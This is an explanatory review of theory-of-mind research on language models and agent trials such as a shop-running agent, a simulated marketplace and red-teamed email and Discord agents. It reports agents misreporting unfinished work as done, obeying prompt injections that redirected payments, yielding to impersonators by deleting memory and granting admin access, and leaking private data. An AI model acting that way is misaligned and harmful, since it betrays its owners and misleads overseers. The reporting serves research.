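The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. A child who answers "the box" knows where the marble is but has not considered what Sally believes. Children start to pass such tests at about four, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025). In another version, a container has a misleading label, and the child must say what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find.

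In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models passed false-belief tests. Leading models could solve 90% of them, according to a summary in Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez (2024), *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions*. The same year, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories led to wrong answers. In one altered story, a person looks at a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model answered that the person would believe the bag contained chocolate.

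*ToMBench* (2024) compares such results to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The classic stories appear in many books and articles, so a model can learn the usual answer along with the story. Ullman's position, as Sarıtaş and colleagues summarize it, is that one can accept the test as valid and still be sceptical of a model that passes it.

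### From what people know to what they do

A system that deals with people needs to predict their actions, and a correct description of their beliefs is useful only if it improves those predictions. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. Three questions follow:

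1. Is Mary aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which would hint that someone's knowledge matters. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 in which three human reviewers found no faults. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models they tested. Guessing would score 50%.

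| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

A score of 15% on the last question is too low to result from guessing. GPT-4o usually called purchases like Mary's unreasonable, which they would be if the buyer knew about the defect.

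In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards a community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its step-by-step reasoning included the phrase "Given that the toolbox contains a dangerous snake". This is a theory-of-mind error, because the prediction depends on knowledge that the neighbour had no way of having. Unlike the reduced model in the food-truck experiment, GPT-4o can usually identify a false belief when asked directly.

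Newer models have not steadily closed the gap. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 34 points lower on actions than on knowledge, and o1 scored only 58.8% on actions, well below the earlier o1-preview. Models predicted behaviour much better in stories about health care providers than in other stories, possibly because safety training had made them more alert to medical risks.

### What a character saw and what the character believes

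A model can wrongly predict where Sally will look because it misreads the scene or because it makes a theory-of-mind error. Suppose Sally is still in the room when Anne moves the marble to the box, but has her back turned. If the model answers that Sally saw the move, it has misread the scene. If it answers that she didn't see the move but still predicts that she will look in the box, it has read the scene correctly and made a theory-of-mind error.

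Sarıtaş and colleagues classify tests using one category for what people perceive and others for what they know and believe. Two tests from 2024, Percept-ToMi and Percept-FANToM, cover both perceptions and beliefs, so researchers can see where a model goes wrong.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using HiToM, a test built on stories in which characters move objects between containers and sometimes lie about it. In a story about a pumpkin, an order-0 question asks where the pumpkin really is. An order-1 question asks where a character named Ethan thinks it is, an order-2 question asks where Olivia thinks Ethan thinks it is, and so on up to order 4.

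The model Qwen3-32B answered the questions with and without long reasoning beforehand. The number that both versions answered correctly fell from 233 at order 0, which asks where an object is, to 135 at order 1, which asks where one person thinks it is. It fell further to 87 at order 2 and 58 at order 4. Few practical decisions depend on fourth-order beliefs, but much of the drop comes between orders 0 and 1. The model had kept track of the objects, so most of its errors were about what the characters believed.

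### Predicting a move without answering it

A correct prediction is also useless if the system does not act on it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, therefore distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They measure the first by the share of correct predictions and the second by regret, the reward a player misses over T rounds:

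regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t), for t = 1 to T

Here r_t is what the player earns in round t, and r*_t is what the best response to that particular partner would have earned.

The simplest experiment is rock-paper-scissors against a partner that makes the same choice 100 times in a row. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, so a perfect player would score 100 and a random one would average zero. The table converts the results to points per 100 rounds.

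| Player | Correct predictions | Score if it had acted on its predictions | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 95 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 88 | 14 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 95 | 46 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 96 | 92 |

Llama 2 repeatedly predicted that its opponent would play rock, yet it chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. Mixing the three equally is the game's equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, but it makes no use of what the model has learned about this opponent. Choosing zero in the game of guessing two-thirds of the average is a similar mistake, because zero is the equilibrium choice but takes no account of what the other players are likely to guess.

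The gap between Mixtral's predictions and its actions also appeared in two other games. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Mixtral predicted its partner's moves more than 97% of the time in both games. It still missed out on about 2.1 points per round in the Battle of the Sexes and 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, about ten times what it would have missed by acting on its predictions.

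Riemer and colleagues then told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to do, as in the second run of the substitution test. In rock-paper-scissors, the model still missed out on 0.24 points per round, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximizing its reward. The simple program missed out on only 0.08, although it had to learn both the payoffs and its partner's habits by playing.

When a model is given its partner's true move, the remaining loss must be a planning error, because the model can't have misjudged the partner. The loss still counts as poor functional theory of mind. Long prompts seem to contribute to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the loss fell from 0.77 to 0.24 points per round when the researchers removed the table of payoffs from the prompt.

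A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better. It scored about 93 in rock-paper-scissors against a partner with a fixed choice, although it predicted only 64% of that partner's moves correctly. It scored only about 9 against a partner playing tit-for-tat, which responds to the player's moves. A good score against a partner whose choice is fixed is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well against one that reacts to its moves.

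*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still lists this "knowing-doing gap" as a criticism of theory-of-mind tests. A possible example comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put models in simulated nuclear crises. In open-ended scenarios, GPT-5.2 wrote that its position was getting worse but kept choosing restraint. Under a deadline, it escalated to nuclear war. However, its restraint may have reflected a trained reluctance to use force rather than a failure to use what it had predicted.

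### Expecting people to choose rationally

A model can also fail when it acts on predictions that assume people are more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues found that models overrate human rationality using choices13k, a data set of people's choices between pairs of gambles. For example, if the options were $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, someone who maximizes expected value would take the gamble, which is worth $5 on average, but many people would prefer the certain $4.

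At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each, which gives the share who prefer each gamble. Liu and colleagues compared models' predictions with these shares and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o answered immediately, its predictions correlated at 0.48 with people's choices and 0.28 with the rule. When it reasoned step by step, the correlation with people's choices rose to 0.61, while the correlation with the rule rose much more, to 0.94.

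The bias also grew with model size. With step-by-step reasoning, the correlation with the rule was 0.57 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 0.80 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

The evidence on newer models is indirect, because it concerns their own choices rather than their predictions of other people's. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five models and 360 people three psychological tasks. In one, players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet points on the colour of the box that hid a coin. People staked about a quarter of their points when the colours were split almost evenly, and more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, staked around 90% whatever the odds. If either model assumed people would bet as it does, it would badly underestimate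 their caution.

People also settle for less than the best option when they would be penalized for searching further. Nguyen and colleagues had models predict people's routes through a maze with four targets, where people lost points for every step. The small model Mistral 7B predicted the routes better overall than Llama 3 70B or a hand-built model of human memory. But the memory model better captured people's tendency to take a nearby target instead of looking for the most valuable one.

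### Guessing games

The guessing game tests whether a model also overestimates how many steps ahead people think. The models Alekseenko and colleagues tested overestimated this when the target was two-thirds of the average. The researchers described sixteen earlier game set-ups to the models, rather than having them play people live, and collected 50 answers per model for each set-up (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*).

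How much the error hurts a model's performance depends on the game. When the target was half the average, people averaged about 27, so the winning number was about 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4's average of 12.72 was very close. Llama-4-Maverick's average of 2.00 was slightly closer than the average person's guess, but in the two-thirds version it was much further away. This may be why Dolan reports that models often outperform people at such games, while HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that they often play "too smart" and lose.

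Larger models again assumed that their opponents would reason further ahead. The smallest Llama models guessed about as high as people or higher, and the largest guessed close to zero. With only two players and a target of two-thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so zero is a safe choice whatever the opponent does. The models chose low numbers, but none of their explanations correctly identified this, and they kept trying to predict the opponent when they didn't need to.

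In a less famous game, models reasoned less deeply than people. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 units of money and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Someone who ignores the opponent asks for 20, and someone who expects this asks for 19. According to *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), every advanced model tested except GPT-3.5 tended to choose one of these two numbers, while people reasoned further. Models may have chosen low numbers in the guessing game partly because they had read about its well-known equilibrium.

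Language models also played too simply in a tournament run in late 2025, reported in *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026). In the game, two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever makes more trips to a state wins it. An even split gives about 11 trips to each state. The most successful human entry in the first tournament was 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13. It makes few trips to four states so that it can beat an even split in the other five.

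People took all the top ten places, even when there were as many model entries as people, roughly 200. The models' entries were simpler and more stereotyped. Thinking further ahead than the other entries required gave no clear advantage, as in the guessing game. The models' tendency to overrate opponents, which looked general earlier, therefore depends on the game, and the evidence for it is strongest where the model can calculate an ideal answer.

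People also behave differently when they know they are playing against a language model. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* reports on a three-player guessing game in which the target was two-thirds of the average guess. Against models, 15.3% of people chose zero, compared with 4.2% against other people. A model that predicts low guesses therefore makes smaller errors when people know they are playing against models.

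Most of these results come from models answering only once, so they do not show how well a model learns about its opponents. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that even models with poor first guesses could improve with enough feedback. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares models with records of real people who played several rounds and found out after each one whether they had won.

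### When longer reasoning lowers scores

Reasoning models greatly outperform other models in mathematics. Gong and colleagues compared nine models on three tests to see whether reasoning also helps them work out what people believe. HiToM covers beliefs about beliefs, ToMATO uses conversations between language models playing characters, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with long reasoning.

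| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without and with reasoning | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, without and with reasoning | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Reasoning helped on ToMBench, hurt on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. The researchers identify two types of error. The first is slow thinking collapse, in which a model reasons for too long and gets the answer wrong. Most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were very long, with a peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Harder questions also lead to longer answers, but difficulty doesn't explain why o3's accuracy on the same questions fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest.

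A simpler explanation for part of this is that some models may have run out of space before they could answer. Such failures would be weak evidence about how well they understand other minds. Where they could, the researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens (words and word fragments), which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters in English. DeepSeek-R1's errors peak in that range. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which fits either explanation.

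The second type of error is option matching, in which a model given a list of possible answers searches for support for one of them instead of following the story. Without the list, DeepSeek-R1's score on HiToM rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning dropped from 55.7% to 51.0%. This is a test-taking error, and removing the options makes the test more realistic because real conversations do not usually supply a list of possible beliefs.

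None of the nine models was newer than 2025, so later reasoning models may behave differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that ToMATO's answers come from thoughts that the role-playing models wrote down before they spoke. A high score therefore shows skill at inferring the thoughts of characters that other models invented, but not necessarily those of people.

### Missing understanding or unused knowledge

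Some researchers attribute these failures to a lack of understanding. Ullman's altered stories are good evidence for this, since a person who understands why Sally looks in the basket does not get confused when the container is transparent. Others think that models have much of the necessary knowledge but do not apply it, in which case better prompts or training could fix the problem. Gong and colleagues lean toward this second view, concluding that a poor reasoning strategy rather than a lack of ability lowers scores on HiToM.

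Prompts helped early on. *FANToM* (2023) noted that worked examples and step-by-step reasoning improved models' performance, although they still did worse than people. Gu and colleagues tested this more directly. Before asking what Mary would do, they reminded the model of its own answer about whether she knew about the mould.

| Model | Actions: no help | Actions: step by step | Actions: reminder | Judgements: no help | Judgements: step by step | Judgements: reminder |
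|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 62.8 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2 | 57.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 77.2 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 39.4 | 84.1 |

The reminder adds no new facts about the story, so the large improvement in predicting actions is strong evidence that the models already had the information about what Mary knows and did not use it. But the reminder also indicates that Mary's ignorance matters, which a person would work out without help. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely helped. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o and Llama misjudged most of the actions, so failure to use the information about what Mary knows cannot fully explain their errors.

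Riemer and colleagues found similarly mixed results in their games, where a prompt that helped in one kind of interaction could hurt in another. Adding three examples of good reasoning to the prompt reduced Llama 3's loss from 2.5 to 0.5 points per round in the Battle of the Sexes, but raised it from 0.9 to 2.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Training on records of human choices is a more general approach. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, says that models trained this way can sometimes predict choices impressively well across different people and tasks, but argues that accurate predictions do not show that a model has identified why people choose as they do. A model might learn that people often refuse a risky bet without learning whether they fear the loss or have misread the odds. If they have misread the odds, its predictions would fail once someone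 explained the odds more clearly.

The reminder is the most practical of these fixes for anyone building a system on such a model, since the system can have the model consider what a person knows before predicting what they will do. In Gu and colleagues' stories, the researchers already knew which fact Mary was missing, but a system dealing with a real customer would first have to work out which of the many facts it has are unknown to the customer.

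## Language-model agents dealing with customers, rivals and teammates, from 2025

Since 2025, companies and researchers have given language models money, email accounts and code to manage, and let them deal with people and other programs for days or weeks at a time. A model used this way is called an agent. Transcripts of these trials often show what an agent knew about a counterpart before making a mistake.

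The transcripts can help show whether an agent misjudged someone or was too willing to help. Developers train language models to be helpful, so a shopkeeping agent that gives a discount to someone who would have paid full price may have misjudged the customer or may just have granted a request. If the agent keeps giving the discount after learning that the customer would pay full price, a wrong belief is probably not the cause.

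### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers online and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. A partner company, Andon Labs, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius had instructions to make a profit.

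Claudius lost money instead. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. Its purchase of a large batch of cubes, which were then to be sold below cost, caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

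Claudius could have avoided some of these mistakes without predicting what customers would do. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15. Instead of accepting, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Another customer asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius began its reply with "You make an excellent point!" and later announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

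A wrong belief about customers does not explain this failure well, because it recurred after the customer had supplied the relevant fact. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests, and reports that memory was also a substantial problem. Claudius did not act on what it had correctly stated, much like the models that predicted "rock" and then failed to play paper. Its mistake with the cubes was different, because it had not looked up their cost.

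### A manager, a checklist and an election

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the new setup let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of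 shared weakness "monoculture collapse".

A checklist worked better than the manager. Claudius had to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Customers then faced higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic. Part of the improvement may also have come from customers beginning to tire of asking for discounts.

Claudius was still easy to deceive. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted the claim, a theory-of-mind error because it treated a prank as an honest report. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius mistook this for a vote on who should hold the job and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive.

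In another case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were enthusiastic until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan. Unlike the problem with the discounts, this one was solved by giving the agents a fact they lacked.

Anthropic later let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the agent, and they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

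Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, the AI manager of one such store in San Francisco. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. The lapse came from lost context rather than a wrong belief about the employee. In September 2026, a Slashdot headline described a San Francisco store with no customers, nothing useful for sale and mounting losses. The agent may have misjudged what shoppers wanted, but losses alone can't establish that.

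### Buyers that stop at the first offer

Agents can also do the shopping. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models represented both sides. In the larger version, 100 buying agents looked for meals or building work among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A buyer could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

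U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for, including extras such as parking, and 0 otherwise.

For example, if a meal costs $10 on average, then V is $20 and a suitable meal at that price scores 10. If only half the restaurants have the required parking and the agent doesn't check, the average score is 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0. Comparing prices matters less. If suitable offers are spread evenly between $8 and $12, taking the cheapest of three instead of the first lowers the average price from $10 to $9.

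When the researchers gave each buyer the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score. When buyers had to search for themselves, going from 3 search results to 100 cut the total score by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

One likely reason is that buyers usually accepted the first offer they received, between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. Even GPT-4.1, which did this least often, chose the first offer 60% of the time when hiring a building contractor, and the third only 13%. In such a market, a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving its service.

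A buyer might behave this way because it wrongly expects later offers to be no better, or because it pays as soon as an offer looks acceptable and has no expectations about other sellers. Bansal and colleagues favour the second explanation. Telling the buyer that two cheaper offers were on their way would help to separate the two, because the behaviour should stop only if a mistaken forecast caused it.

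### Sellers that lie

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put false claims in their descriptions. These businesses invented awards and customer reviews, warned of food poisoning at competitors, or used prompt injection, inserting text that looked like a system instruction to choose them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the more aggressive form of prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

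A buyer agent that believes a restaurant's invented award is real has made a theory-of-mind error about the restaurant's honesty. A buyer that obeys an instruction injected into the restaurant's text has made a different mistake, because it treats the text as if it came from someone with authority over the buyer. A better understanding of what restaurants want would not necessarily prevent this second mistake.

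Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to deceive, but as a shopping agent it accepted the first offer every time in some conditions.

### Strangers who use the owner's name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that, unlike the buyers, had to work out who they were dealing with. Six agents had email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Each had an owner with authority over it. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The study describes individual cases and does not estimate how often such failures happen.

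In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash refused to cooperate in the channel where it had already been talking with the researcher, because it detected that the account still had the researcher's permanent ID. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. There, Ash accepted the researcher as Chris, deleted the files containing its memory and instructions, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

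Under the substitution test, this resembles a perception error. Ash acted correctly when it had the requester's true identity and failed when it relied on a display name. Its expectations about what owners and strangers may ask for were good enough in both conversations.

In a similar mix-up that involved no attacker, an agent called Flux read its own messages in a shared channel and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to resolve the confusion.

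Other agents knew that they were not dealing with their owner. One, Jarvis, refused to give out a social security number from its owner's email when asked for it directly. When asked for the full email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. The refusal suggests that Jarvis understood what to withhold from a stranger but did not apply that understanding to the full email.

The hardest case to classify began when Ash made a real mistake by naming six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained and then rejected every remedy as insufficient. Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory files, offered to delete the whole main memory file, and then withdrew that offer as disproportionate. It then agreed to leave the server. It said "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but kept replying.

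Ash may have misjudged Alex's goal, since it treated an escalating test as a sincere attempt to put things right. But it gave in to a further demand even after calling an earlier one disproportionate. When its owner said it could stay, Ash agreed at once, although it had learned nothing new about Alex's motives. This fits Shapira and colleagues' broader diagnosis that agents tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or coercive, because they have no reliable model of whom they serve and what they owe to others.

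The agents also resisted some attacks. A researcher emailed two of them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the owner's Discord account, so the check would have failed if an impostor had controlled that account.

### Two programmers and one program

Agents that work together have no reason to deceive each other, so their failures are a better test of whether they can anticipate a willing partner. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source code libraries. Each task has two new features that can coexist but usually require changes to the same parts of the code. Two agents each build one feature in a separate copy of the code. They can send messages but cannot see each other's work. The researchers then merge the two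 sets of changes and test both features.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The amount of work does not explain the gap, since the single agent also had to get both features right.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent added a feature and features failed independently, the two-agent result would imply success rates of 57% (0.686^1.5) for three agents and 47% (0.686²) for four. The actual rates were well below these, which suggests that coordination became harder as the group grew.

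Agents spent up to 20% of their steps messaging each other, which reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly increase their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use. Their edits did not conflict, but the program still failed.

The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes.

| Cause | Share | Example |
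|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent hears what code its partner will add, then works as if that code won't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100 to 104 and reports it finished, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

With only 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 28% to 56%. Only the expectation failures look like theory-of-mind errors, and even these have other possible explanations. By definition, the partner in these cases had clearly communicated its plan, but the agent may have disbelieved it, lost track of it, or failed to use it. In the commitment example, the partner did hold a false belief, but only because it trusted a false report.

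Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that training contributes to the problem. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers, but a teammate working in a separate copy of the code can offer only such claims. The hypothesis would not explain why agents also left direct questions unanswered.

### What the failure taxonomy counts

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published a widely used classification of failures in systems of several language-model agents. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the classification has 14 types of failure in three groups: problems with the specification, such as ambiguous instructions (41.77% of failures), misalignment between agents (36.94%), and poor checking of the result (21.30%). These percentages may not describe the full data set, because *Silent Failure* says that Cemri and colleagues analysed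 more than 200 runs across seven systems, while *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a data set of more than 1,600.

The middle group, misalignment between agents, covers much more than wrong beliefs about partners. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to runs of its own agents and reported each type separately. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3% of failures. The largest part, 13.2 percentage points, came from agents whose actions contradicted their own reasoning, and another 7.4 points came from agents that drifted away from the task. Ignoring another agent's input accounted for 1.9 points and withholding information for 0.8.

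None of the six types in that group is specifically a wrong belief about a partner. Reid and colleagues do give this problem its own category, "deficient theory of mind", separate from communication failures, but the two can be hard to tell apart in a transcript. An agent that doesn't mention a change may wrongly assume its partner already knows about it, or may have forgotten to mention it.

A single failure can also have several causes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a classification from October, therefore allows more than one label per failure. It covers only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether such failures are becoming rarer.

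### Which failures have shrunk

Agents have improved most clearly in ordinary business. Between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's shop stopped losing money in most weeks, though its tools and procedures also changed. Agents also seem to have become better at resisting false advertising, since the older GPT-4o accepted many claims that Sonnet 4.5 ignored.

Sonnet 4.5, which took part in three of these trials, helped run a profitable shop and resisted dishonest restaurants, but it accepted first offers and did poorly as a teammate. Improvement in one kind of dealing is therefore weak evidence of improvement in the others. None of the controlled trials used a model released after early 2026, and the later shop reports do not include comparable measurements.

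### Better predictions or less need for them

Developers can respond to these failures by building agents that understand others better or by reducing how much agents have to predict. TCAS units already do the latter when they coordinate their instructions to the crews of two aircraft.

Identity checks are the simplest example. Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's permanent Discord ID in an agent's instructions, so that copying the owner's display name no longer fools the agent in a new channel. This would probably have stopped the false Chris. It would not have helped against Alex, who used no false identity, or against a thief who controlled the owner's real account. A Discord ID also works only on Discord, and an agent may use several platforms.

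Khatua and colleagues propose that teammates make commitments their partners can check, so that they don't have to guess whether a promise will hold. An agent would paste a function's exact definition instead of just announcing that it is ready, name the lines it will change, and test the combined code before reporting success. Successful pairs sometimes did parts of this without instruction. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs had conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that planned early may have been better in other ways, but the difference held at nearly every level of difficulty.

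By talking to each other, agents can also correct wrong assumptions that nobody anticipated. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Doug explained to another, Mira, how to download research papers, wrongly assuming that they had the same software. Mira tried the instructions, reported that it had no browser and that the website had blocked its download, and asked how Doug handled this. These details made the problem easy to fix, and Doug suggested another address, which worked.

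Marketplaces could use a similar rule. Collecting offers and delivering them all at once would remove the reward for answering first, even if the buying agents were no more willing to wait. Bansal and colleagues also mention a Google payment protocol that uses digitally signed "mandates" for purchases by agents. A signature can help prove who authorized a payment, but not whether the seller's claims are true, such as a restaurant's claim that it has parking.

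Protocols also have drawbacks. Claudius's checklist made customers wait longer, and a strict identity check could lock out a real owner who had lost an account. Protocols also cover only what their designers thought to include. The two programmers who agreed on line numbers but not on values still needed to predict that their partner might choose different values.

Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, argue that better models alone will not be enough and that how the agents are organized also matters. But *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Cemri and colleagues, in an early version of their study, also tried clearer roles and better coordination and found these insufficient on their own.

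For agents that share a goal, checkable commitments seem a better place to start than better predictions, because each partner is willing to share what the other would otherwise have to predict. Strangers and rivals may withhold that information or lie, so an agent still has to judge their intentions. Neither approach stops an agent from being too eager to please. A shopkeeping agent that knows exactly who is asking for a discount and why may still grant it, unless a rule makes that decision instead.

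## Tests aimed at wrong assumptions about others

After a robotaxi drives past a school bus or a shopkeeping agent gives away its stock, investigators have to reconstruct the system's assumptions about what people would do. A good test would reveal a wrong assumption before it causes a failure. The oldest and cheapest kind of test compares the system's forecasts of people's behavior with recordings of what they did.

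### Scoring forecasts against recordings

An open-loop test gives a forecasting program the start of a recorded traffic scene and compares its forecast with what happened next. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between the forecast positions and the real ones:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ √[(x_t − x̂_t)² + (y_t − ŷ_t)²], for t = 1 to T

Here (x_t, y_t) is the real position at step t, and the hats mark the forecast. Many programs forecast several paths for each road user. Researchers often score these programs with minADE, which counts only the path closest to the real one, typically out of six. A program that gives the right path a probability of 1% therefore scores as well as one that gives it 99%.

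An average can also hide rare but dangerous mistakes. Suppose one program predicts every vehicle's position a metre too far to one side, which is harmless. Another is exact in 99 encounters out of 100, but in the last it wrongly predicts that a driver will yield, and its error is 20 metres. The second program causes a crash, even though its average error is 0.2 metres, a fifth of the first's.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how closely average displacement error (ADE) correlates with driving quality. They calculated ADE for eight forecasting programs on traffic recorded in a simulator. Then they used each program to guide a simulated car through 50 scenes in which other road users responded to the car, and rated the driving for safety, speed and smoothness. They ran these driving tests with both a simple planner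 and a sophisticated one that accounts for uncertainty and other road users' reactions.

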